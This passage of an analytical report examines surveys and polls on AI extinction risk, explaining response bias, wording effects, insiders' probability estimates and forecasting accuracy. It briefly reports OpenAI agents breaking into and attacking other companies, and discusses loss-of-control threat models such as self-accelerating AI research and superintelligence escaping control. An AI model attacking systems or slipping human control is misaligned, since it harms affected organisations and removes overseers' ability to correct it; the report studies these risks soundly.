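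3*p* ÷ (3*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.40

Solving this gives 2.2*p* = 0.40, so *p* is about 0.18. An observed 40% would then conceal a true share of 18%.

Suppose a survey invites 10,000 researchers, of whom 1,818 are worried and 8,182 are not. If 33% of the worried researchers and 11% of the others reply, the survey gets 600 responses from worried researchers and 900 from the others. The response rate is then 15% and the worried share of respondents is 40%, as in 2023.

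| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, relative to others | True share behind an observed 40% |
|---|---|
| 3 times as likely | 18% |
| 2 times as likely | 25% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% |

The defender thought a factor of three implausible, because the invitation did not mention risk and response rates differed by a factor of at most about 1.5 between demographic groups, such as junior and senior authors. If differences of opinion affect response rates by a similar amount, the true share is between 31% and 50%. That range depends on a judgment about what is likely. The response rate alone only shows that the true share is between 6%, if all the researchers who didn't respond in 2023 were unworried, and 91%, if all of them were worried.

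Even in the pessimistic case, the 18% of authors at the leading AI venues who are concerned would number in the thousands. The median is more sensitive to who replies. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so if worried researchers had been just 5% more likely to reply than the others, the corrected share would fall below half and the median below 10%. "About half of those who replied gave 10% or more" is therefore a safer summary of the 2024 result than "the typical researcher says 10%".

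Surveys that select AI researchers in similar ways can still get different results. In 2019 another team wrote to 2,652 people who had published at two of the same conferences, and 524 (20%) replied. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. The difference could come from timing, the questionnaire or who replied, so a gap of two or three points between experts and the public is too small to mean much.

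### People whom the surveys miss

Surveys of published authors probably under-represent staff at the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems most closely and may be more or less worried than academics. Some evidence suggests little difference. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the medians for industry and academic respondents in 2023 were both at least 5%. But those industry respondents had published at a conference, so they may not resemble colleagues who don't publish their work.

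Public statements by insiders show that some are very worried, but not whether they are one in two or one in fifty. A few have given high estimates. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), an Anthropic researcher put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of leading AI companies and had released twelve of them when the Czech technology site SMARTmania reported on the series in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The makers acknowledged that they had found people through their own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety teams were over-represented. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic. Measuring how common such worry is would require asking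 the same question of a random sample of a company's whole staff, including the engineers and salespeople who never post about extinction.

The large public samples came from the United States, Britain and Germany, which together hold about 6% of the world's population, while the samples of published researchers are international. Comparing the AI Impacts researchers with American voters therefore mixes the effects of expertise and country. Researchers who studied in Asia gave higher estimates, which suggests that country could matter a good deal, but we can't infer from their answers what the public in China or India thinks. Pew surveyed only experts and members of the public who live in the United States, which avoids this problem but limits its findings to one country.

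## How the wording of the question changes the gap

The gap between experts and the public can depend on how the question is worded, even when researchers survey the right people. Some wording effects, which are changes in the answers caused by the question or its answer scale, are far larger than any measured difference between the two groups. Wording also affects the two groups differently, because surveys usually ask experts for probabilities and ask the public how concerned they are.

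### Concern and probability

Four polls of US adults in September 2026 show how much wording matters. In an online Public First poll for Politico, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern instead, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked whether people worried about harm, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* asked about the conduct of AI companies.

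| Poll | US adults | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 | The risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News, 16–18 September | 2,051 | Whether AI will act on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they had not |
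| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 | Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% were concerned |

The two results of 73% come from different questions, so they don't confirm each other. For example, someone who thinks AI could never threaten human survival may still think AI companies are careless about fraud.

Politico's poll question could support several headline figures, depending on which answers are counted. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the remaining answers: 15% called the risk extremely small, 7% saw no risk and 15% could not answer. So 17% of Americans thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 37% saw at least a significant risk, 63% at least a moderate one, and 78% some risk. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% say AI "could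 destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, that figure should be 78%, since people who call the risk extremely small still think AI could destroy humanity.

The scale also jumps from "extremely small" to "moderate". A person who puts the risk at 3% has no obvious answer to choose, and many AI researchers give probabilities of about that size.

The ten-point difference between the Politico and Quinnipiac headline figures may come entirely from people who gave no answer, who made up 15% of Politico's sample and about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among those who did answer, 74% saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's poll (63 ÷ 85) and 74% were concerned in Quinnipiac's (73 ÷ 98). The matching percentages don't show that the two questions measure the same thing, and the people who didn't answer Politico's question might have split differently from the rest.

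People can be concerned about an outcome without expecting it. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, but only 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If concern meant expectation, many people would have to expect AI to threaten humanity without doing them much harm first.

Quinnipiac's earlier poll suggests that people asked about AI and human survival may be reporting their general attitude to AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by phone (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*) and found that 80% were concerned about AI in general, including 38% who were very concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September, when the question named human survival, 38% were again very concerned. However, six months of alarming news came between the two polls, so a real rise in worry could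 have hidden an effect of the wording.

Asking whether a risk is *likely* gives a much lower figure than asking whether it is concerning. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Some of the gap between that 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% must reflect the summer's news, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company. But a voter who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully say that it isn't likely and that she is very concerned about it.

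Jain's phrase "don't care" is too strong, because people can put other things first and still care. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. The same caution applies to the UCL survey's 3% for existential risk.

Making people choose between two dangers has a similar effect. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using it to harm others. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, a minority, 33%, chose harm by autonomous AI, and 52% chose harm by humans using AI. CBS also described its own finding in two ways. It wrote in its article that most Americans "worry", but titled the accompanying video *Most Americans think AI will harm humans*, which describes a prediction.

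### The event and the deadline

Experts' answers also change with the wording. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. The researchers were drawn from the same list and surveyed in the same month, so wording alone could explain a 13-point difference between two groups.

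Part of that spread came from three versions of the extinction question, which the team gave to different respondents.

| The question asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment from … | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

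The last version describes a narrower event than the first. If humans lose control of advanced AI and die out as a result, AI advances have caused their extinction, so the narrower event can't be more probable. Yet the researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high. Each researcher answered only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The most likely explanation is that the question about control included a cause, and people find an outcome more believable when they can picture how it would happen.

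The 100-year deadline barely changed the researchers' answers. This may be because nearly all those who fear extinction expect it within a century, or because the researchers were judging how dangerous AI is in general, without thinking much about dates. The XPT's AI experts gave figures for several dates side by side, and their figures differed sharply by date. Deadlines probably affect people's answers more when they see several at once.

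Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how a question describes the milestone. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. It is hard to see why a job would take another 69 years to become automatable once machines were better at every task in it. Respondents may have thought of laws, customs and costs when asked about occupations, and of laboratory results when asked about tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, say that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

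A survey can ask how probable an event is by a given date, or by what date it will reach a given probability. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public both kinds of question about when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. The median probability given for 2034 was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public. Asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, both groups had a median of 2050. A newspaper could accurately report that the public expects such systems sooner than the researchers do, or that the two groups agree. The results are consistent because people can differ about the next decade and still agree about a later date.

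### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect on record in this field comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, which accompanied the XPT. When asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. When asked for it as odds (one in some number), after seeing some familiar small risks for comparison, they gave a median of about one in 15 million.

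Those answers differ by a factor of 750,000. In the influenza experiment that Slovic and colleagues described in 1980, changing the form of the question changed the average answer by a factor of about 60.

Both answers are hard to believe. A 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 is five times the chance of dying in a crash over 50 years of driving, and few people live as if they believed the risk were that high. The odds answer implies that extinction is less likely than a fatal crash on a single car trip.

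The percentage format probably pushes answers up. People rarely type decimals, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely tends to answer 1% or 2%, which are large risks by everyday standards. The odds format may push answers down. People shown risks of one in several hundred thousand may take those as a guide to the size of answer the researchers expect, then go lower because extinction seems less likely than an ordinary accident. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of events this improbable, and that its numbers may be too high or too low.

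The answer format changes how much more worried the experts look than the public. In the tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%. If the public's figure is 5%, the groups nearly agree, but if it is one in 15 million, the experts' estimate is 900,000 times as high. The first comparison is better because both groups answered in percentages. But if the public's 5% is mostly an effect of asking for a percentage, some of the experts' 6% may be too. The experts had months to debate and revise their answers, which should have made them less dependent on the format, though the size of that effect is unknown.

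### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can look like a large one. Few researchers answer 7% or 8%, so a group's median tends to stay at 5% until half its members answer 10% or more, and then jumps to 10%. This is why the question about control had a median of 10% in 2023, while the other versions had a median of 5%. The 51% at the top of Grace and colleagues' range must be the share who answered 10% or more to that question, because no other version had a median of 10%. If that share had been a couple of points lower, the median would probably have been 5% too.

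The survey at the Harvard book talk shows the same thing with preset answer ranges. After Soares spoke, the audience's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by about six points, while the median rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The median moved one step on the answer scale, and that step was 20 points wide.

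An answer of "50%" is also ambiguous, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, not only when they have weighed the evidence and found it even. Politico's poll let people decline to answer, and 15% did. If the pollsters had asked for a percentage and those people had all typed 50, they would have contributed 7.5 percentage points to the public's mean.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* offers weak evidence that some people give 50% as a fallback answer. It asked each group to guess the other's median probability for 2034. The actual medians were 25% and 30%, but each group's median guess was 50%. When members of the public guessed their own group's median, about which they knew more, their median guess was 40%. Fallback answers would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the other group was more convinced. The answers in years favour the sincere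 belief, because each group also expected the other to name an earlier date than it did.

Uninformed answers of 50% usually distort a mean more than a median. If 80 people believe the risk is 1% and 20 others answer 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 1%. Extreme answers also distort the mean more when people estimate dates. When members of the public guessed the year their own group would name for a 50% chance of machine experience, the median guess was 2050 and the mean was 2118.

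The median isn't always reliable, however. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the mean across all versions of the extinction question was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. Suppose a tenth of the respondents answered 50% only to mean "I don't know". Without them, the mean falls by about a fifth, to (18.2 − 5) ÷ 0.9, or 14.7%. The share at 10% or more falls to 41 ÷ 90, or 46%, so the median drops below 10%, probably to 5%, which would halve it. Rounding up very low estimates can also distort the median. If most people in a group believe 0.2% and type 1%, the group's median is five times too high, while its mean is less than one percentage point too high.

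The share of people above several thresholds is therefore useful alongside the two averages. AI Impacts published these shares for the researchers it surveyed, but pollsters who have the public choose from a list of words can't calculate them.

### Putting two results into one form

The public's answers in the Politico poll can be compared with the 2024 AI Impacts survey by converting both to the share of people above a threshold. The researchers' shares can be calculated directly because they gave probabilities, with 51% giving 10% or higher and 26% giving 25% or higher. The public's share depends on what "moderate" and "significant" meant to the people who chose them.

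| If a 10% risk counts as … | Public at 10% or more | Public, leaving out those who couldn't answer | Researchers at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "moderate" | 63% | 74% | 51% |
| "significant" | 37% | 44% | 51% |

The public is more worried than AI researchers in the upper row and less worried in the lower row. The poll doesn't show which row is right. Most people would surely call a 10% chance of human extinction significant if they thought about it, but many might call a 10% chance of rain small. Respondents probably drew the line in different places, in which case the true share lies between the two rows.

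The two groups were also asked about different events. The researchers judged the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human power, a broader outcome than the destruction of humanity. At most 51% of them would have given destruction alone a chance of at least 10%, so correcting for the difference would, if anything, make the public look more worried relative to the researchers.

The same reasoning gives somewhat firmer evidence that a larger share of the public than of the researchers thinks AI will probably end humanity, whatever the medians are. If "likely" means more likely than not, 27% of the voters in Jain's poll put the chance of extinction above 50%. Only 26% of the researchers gave a chance of 25% or more, so no more than that can have gone above 50%, and they were asked about a wider event, which should have made high answers more common. But some voters may use "likely"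 for a chance of one in four, and the researchers answered 18 months earlier, before much of the news that worried the voters.

These comparisons use two valid kinds of conversion. The first turns a set of probabilities into the share above a threshold, which only discards information. The second uses the probability of a broad event as an upper limit on the probability of a narrower event within it, or the probability of an event by 2050 as a lower limit on its probability by 2100. These limits hold as long as the same people answer both questions and their answers are coherent. The 2023 question about control shows that answers from different people may not be coherent.

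Levels of concern can't be converted into probabilities, so Quinnipiac's 73% can't be compared with the researchers' numbers until someone asks the researchers how concerned they are. Readers also can't calculate a mean from a median without the full set of answers.

Converting a risk estimate from one period to another can be badly wrong. The usual method assumes that the risk is the same every year. The XPT's AI experts gave 3% for extinction by 2100, which over 78 years comes to about 0.04% a year, or roughly 0.3% by 2030. They actually gave 0.02% for 2030, about fifteen times lower, because they expected the danger to grow as AI improved. Comparing Gruetzemacher and colleagues' voters, who judged "the next decade or two", with researchers who judged the indefinite future would require this conversion. Comparing LEAP's experts and public on serious harm by 2050 does not, because both groups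 answered a question with the same wording.

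## Why people who build AI may rate catastrophe higher than other technologists did

In September 2026, three people who had worked at leading AI companies publicly said AI had at least a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The studies of older technologies contain no comparable statements. Industry toxicologists tended to see chemicals as less harmful than other toxicologists did, and nanotechnology scientists worried less than the public about self-replicating robots.

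### What the insiders said

Jacob Coxon started the argument on 8 September by announcing on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. He had therefore worked on making models more capable rather than safer. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. He gave no probability, but wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*.

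Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, so his figure is about future systems.

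Neel Nanda and Geoffrey Irving gave their figures later that month in the interviews filmed by Palisade Research. Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss.

| Person | Position | Outcome | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
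| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now at a non-profit | Human extinction | None reported | About 50% |

Hubinger's estimate is more extreme than it looks because it covers a shorter period. The AI experts in the XPT gave extinction a 1.1% chance by 2050, and he gave it at least nine times that chance by about 2036. Nanda's figure could cover any future date, and it matches the 10% median of the 2024 AI Impacts survey, although the survey question also counted a permanent loss of human power.

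Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. But in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he writes that a substantial group of staff at the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he is not sure they are a majority. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic engineer, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. This is one employee's impression, but it would be surprising to find the same pattern at a reactor manufacturer.

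### No accident record

The experts' risk ratings in the 1979 study closely followed annual deaths, but there is no such count for extinction from AI. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much a record matters. If a system has run *n* times without an accident, the rule puts the chance of an accident on the next run at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After 1,000 reactor-years without an accident, the chance for the next reactor-year is about 0.1%. With no runs at all, the chance is 50%, which comes entirely from the formula's starting assumption. That 50% is not a usable estimate of any risk, but it shows why people without a record find it hard to rule out high probabilities.

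Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly suggested that, inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Experts' estimates do vary widely, which fits that explanation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, has put it below 1%. But the insiders talk as if they take their numbers seriously. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly" believe AI could kill everyone, and Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high".

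The lack of a record allows high estimates but doesn't produce them. Nuclear engineers had no record of the worst accident either, and the Reactor Safety Study reached its odds of 2,000,000 to 1 by analyzing a finished reactor design. Hubinger is judging a machine that has no design. But nanotechnology researchers in 2007 also had no design for self-replicating robots, and only about one in twenty of them saw a risk there.

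People can also estimate AI's risk from the record of other predicted disasters. Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times pointed to nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug, where people mostly averted the predicted disasters by fixing problems as they emerged. Anyone who puts AI in that group gets a low estimate of the risk without any data about AI.

AI systems are starting to build a safety record, but it is hard to use for estimating the risk of catastrophe. Newport noted that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of logs from coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. However, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. Both facts are about present-day systems, whose risk Hubinger calls low.

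### Knowledge of the mechanism

People who build AI may be more worried because they have a specific idea of how a disaster would happen. The route they talk about most is the automation of AI research. An AI system that could do an AI researcher's job would help design a better system, which would help design a still better one, until the process moved faster than people could check it.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at companies that build the most capable models, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make other dangers from AI worse,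 and 17 feared that AI development would move faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could keep improving themselves.

Company and academic researchers disagreed about how close automated research was. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it, whereas academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Most of the participants who were barely concerned were academics. All the company participants said their colleagues regularly discussed these scenarios, and one said leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

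One former company researcher attributed the difference to experience, saying that people inside the labs remember what AI could do two and four years ago, and the arguments for an imminent stall that turned out to be wrong. That experience is a good reason to give weight to insiders' views on the pace of progress, but a weaker reason to trust them on extinction, since nobody has seen it approaching. The same difference would appear if company staff had simply absorbed the opinions around them. Participants reported that colleagues tended to think as they did, and Lambert described a "religious energy" at the labs that distorts how their staff judge technical progress.

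The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. The team invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 who took part came through other participants' recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme. The figure of 20 out of 25 counts the people who named automated research as a severe risk and doesn't measure how likely they thought it was. At least 11 of those 20 (20 + 16 − 25) also had technical doubts about explosive growth, since such doubts appeared in 16 transcripts.

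Insiders' statements have become starker since then. Company founders and chief scientists signed a July 2026 statement, published by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, saying that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, had long expected gradual progress but now sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

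In a November interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarised Christiano's reasoning. Christiano thinks that, unless AI development slows, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Multiplying a third by a half gives about 17%. This is a rough illustration, since developers could combine approaches and a loss of control need not mean extinction, but it shows how someone with a mechanism in mind can reach a double-digit percentage without accident data.

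The best objection is that nobody has seen the mechanism work. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepted that some AI systems already improve parts of their own machinery, including algorithms used to train the underlying model, but argued that they don't come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compared the situation to that of chemists, who can make many components of a living cell but can't assemble a working one. Lambert expects real gains from AI that assists with research, but far smaller gains than the insiders expect, partly because people remain a bottleneck in building models.

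A vivid account of how a catastrophe could happen can also make it seem more likely than it is. Answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey suggest this, since the question about losing control of AI drew higher estimates than the broader question about AI catastrophe. People who build AI work with such details every day, so they may be more prone to this error.

### Worried people chose the field

Fear of catastrophe has been a reason to work on AI, whereas someone who thought reactors would destroy the world had little reason to become a reactor engineer. The debate over AI's dangers was one reason people left OpenAI to create Anthropic, and Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SmartMania. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, puts the chance of doom at 25%. Shapira, in *Google DeepMind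 AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, noted that Turner came up through the rationalist community, an online movement that was debating extinction from AI long before chatbots existed.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose results can be read in two ways. The respondents were about 10% of the 1,090 people emailed, who were mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name.

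Respondents who worked on safety differed sharply from everyone else, and those least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

| Average agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
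|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field suggested that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The data are equally consistent with the opposite explanation, that people read about AI safety because they already worry about AI and skip it if they think the worry is silly. A third factor, such as who their friends are, might also explain both. The vocabulary test makes these explanations harder to separate, because knowing a term like "coherent extrapolated volition" (the idea that AI should pursue what a wiser and better-informed humanity would want) partly reflects time spent in a particular community.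 Only 8% knew it well or fairly well.

The link between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is weak as well as ambiguous. The correlation is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, and 1.29 is 9 ÷ 7), so they probably come from seven people, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the study.

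In one part of the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, a design that could in principle separate learning from selection. The texts included an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about alignment and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Participants' opinions changed little, and not by more than chance could explain. If arguments alone made experts worried, a good one should have had some effect, so the result counts slightly against learning. But the evidence is weak, because only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading is much less exposure than a career.

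Selection probably explains much of the gap between the estimates of people like Hubinger and those of ordinary AI researchers. It explains less about the ordinary researchers' own estimates, because respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as the rest. It also doesn't easily explain people who changed their minds after choosing the field, such as Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of extinction, at first believed that AI would be friendly.

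### Warnings that serve the companies

Another possibility is that the warnings are good for business, as 26% of Americans told Politico. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people took it for "fear marketing". Warning that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Some cynics also suspect that the largest companies are inviting regulation because it would hinder new competitors.

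Insiders know that people may doubt their motives. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade interviews that they should distrust her because the lab pays her salary. Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. His denial is weak evidence, since a marketer would say the same, but he did give up his job.

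Commercial interest seems to have had the opposite effect on industry toxicologists. If danger sells AI, buyers and investors must take it as a sign of capability. But many investors sold shares after the later calls to slow down, Business Today reported, so they don't seem to have welcomed those calls. Anthropic also plans to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That statement is weak evidence for either side, since a company preparing to go public has good reason to disclose anything that might go wrong.

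There is some evidence of what executives say privately. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, relayed an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. Executives who thought the danger was a sales pitch would not need such plans. But the plans were not very private, since they reached a reporter, and a cyberattack of that kind is far short of extinction.

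The stronger objection to the marketing explanation is that people with nothing to sell give similar answers. The 2023 AI Impacts survey suggested little difference between academics and industry staff. The 25 interviewees of 2025 spoke anonymously, and most still named automated AI research as a severe risk. Commercial interest may well affect which warnings a company lets its employees publish, but it doesn't explain well why the employees believe them.

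### Distrust of the companies

An expert's estimate also depends on who they imagine building the technology. Suppose two experts agree that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence this century. One imagines a careful developer whose safeguards fail 4% of the time, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%. The other considers the actual companies, expects their safeguards to fail 20% of the time, and puts the risk at 10%, five times as high.

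Much of what insiders said in September was about the companies. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, told Palisade that the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Staff also complained that the labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said teams there had become more siloed before she left in 2024 and that it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. Irving thought the companies exaggerated how much they needed each other's agreement to slow down.

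The journalist Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI industry think the path of technology is already set and that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. She also found that many were willing to accept the risk for a future of longer, happier lives. Someone who holds both views can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still stay in the industry.

Distrust, though, doesn't explain the high estimates well. In Pew's survey, academic experts had less confidence in US AI companies than company staff did, yet in the 2025 interviews academics were less worried. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" in the post where he gave his figure. High estimates may also cause distrust, because anyone who already expects extinction will think it irresponsible to race towards it.

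### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

All five explanations could be partly true, and public statements can't show how much each contributes. A company could find out by giving all its staff the same anonymous survey when they join and every year after that.

| If the main cause is … | The survey should show … |
|---|---|
| the missing accident record | very wide ranges when people can give a range instead of one number, and estimates that fall if years pass without serious incidents |
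| knowledge of the mechanism | estimates that rise after people gain access to unreleased models, and fall if AI-assisted research stops speeding up |
| selection | high estimates on the first day of work that change little afterwards |
| commercial interest | lower estimates in anonymous answers than in signed ones, and lower ones still among people with no shares |
| distrust of the companies | a large drop when the question assumes a more careful developer |

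It matters that the survey follows the same people over time. Suppose new recruits put the chance of extinction at 8% on average, and employees with three years' service put it at 15%. The longer-serving employees may have become more worried, they may have averaged 15% when they joined, or the less worried people hired with them may have left. A single round of the survey can't show which of these happened. For the same reason, Marks's remark about seniority, even if accurate, doesn't show that senior people learned something alarming.

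Even when the same person's estimate rises, the cause could be company culture rather than knowledge. To tell which, researchers could compare engineers who work on unreleased models with salespeople in the same building, who hear the same conversations but don't see the systems. If both groups' estimates rose equally, the conversations would be the likelier cause.

Distrust is the easiest explanation to test, because it needs only one extra question. The AI Impacts team, for example, could ask half its respondents for the probability of extinction as things stand, and the other half for the probability if one international body built the first superintelligent system under strict outside inspection. If the first group answered 10% and the second 2%, that would mean researchers attribute most of the risk to how companies and governments behave.

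## Whose forecasts about AI have been more accurate

On short-term questions that now have answers, experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate, and both did much better than an educated sample of the public. Experts came closer on AI, though even they expected too little progress. This is some reason to trust experts about what AI will soon be able to do, but much less reason to trust them about extinction, because people with the best short-term records were about as worried about it as those with the worst.

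### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, so a score has to allow for uncertainty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

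Because errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so. Claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

Forecasters' scores are comparable only when they answered the same questions. In Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a forecaster reports scoring 0.23 in one tournament, which earned 17th place out of 378, and 0.17 in another, which earned 31st out of 842. Both results were in the top 5%, so the questions in the first tournament were probably harder.

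### The XPT questions that have answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. These covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance.

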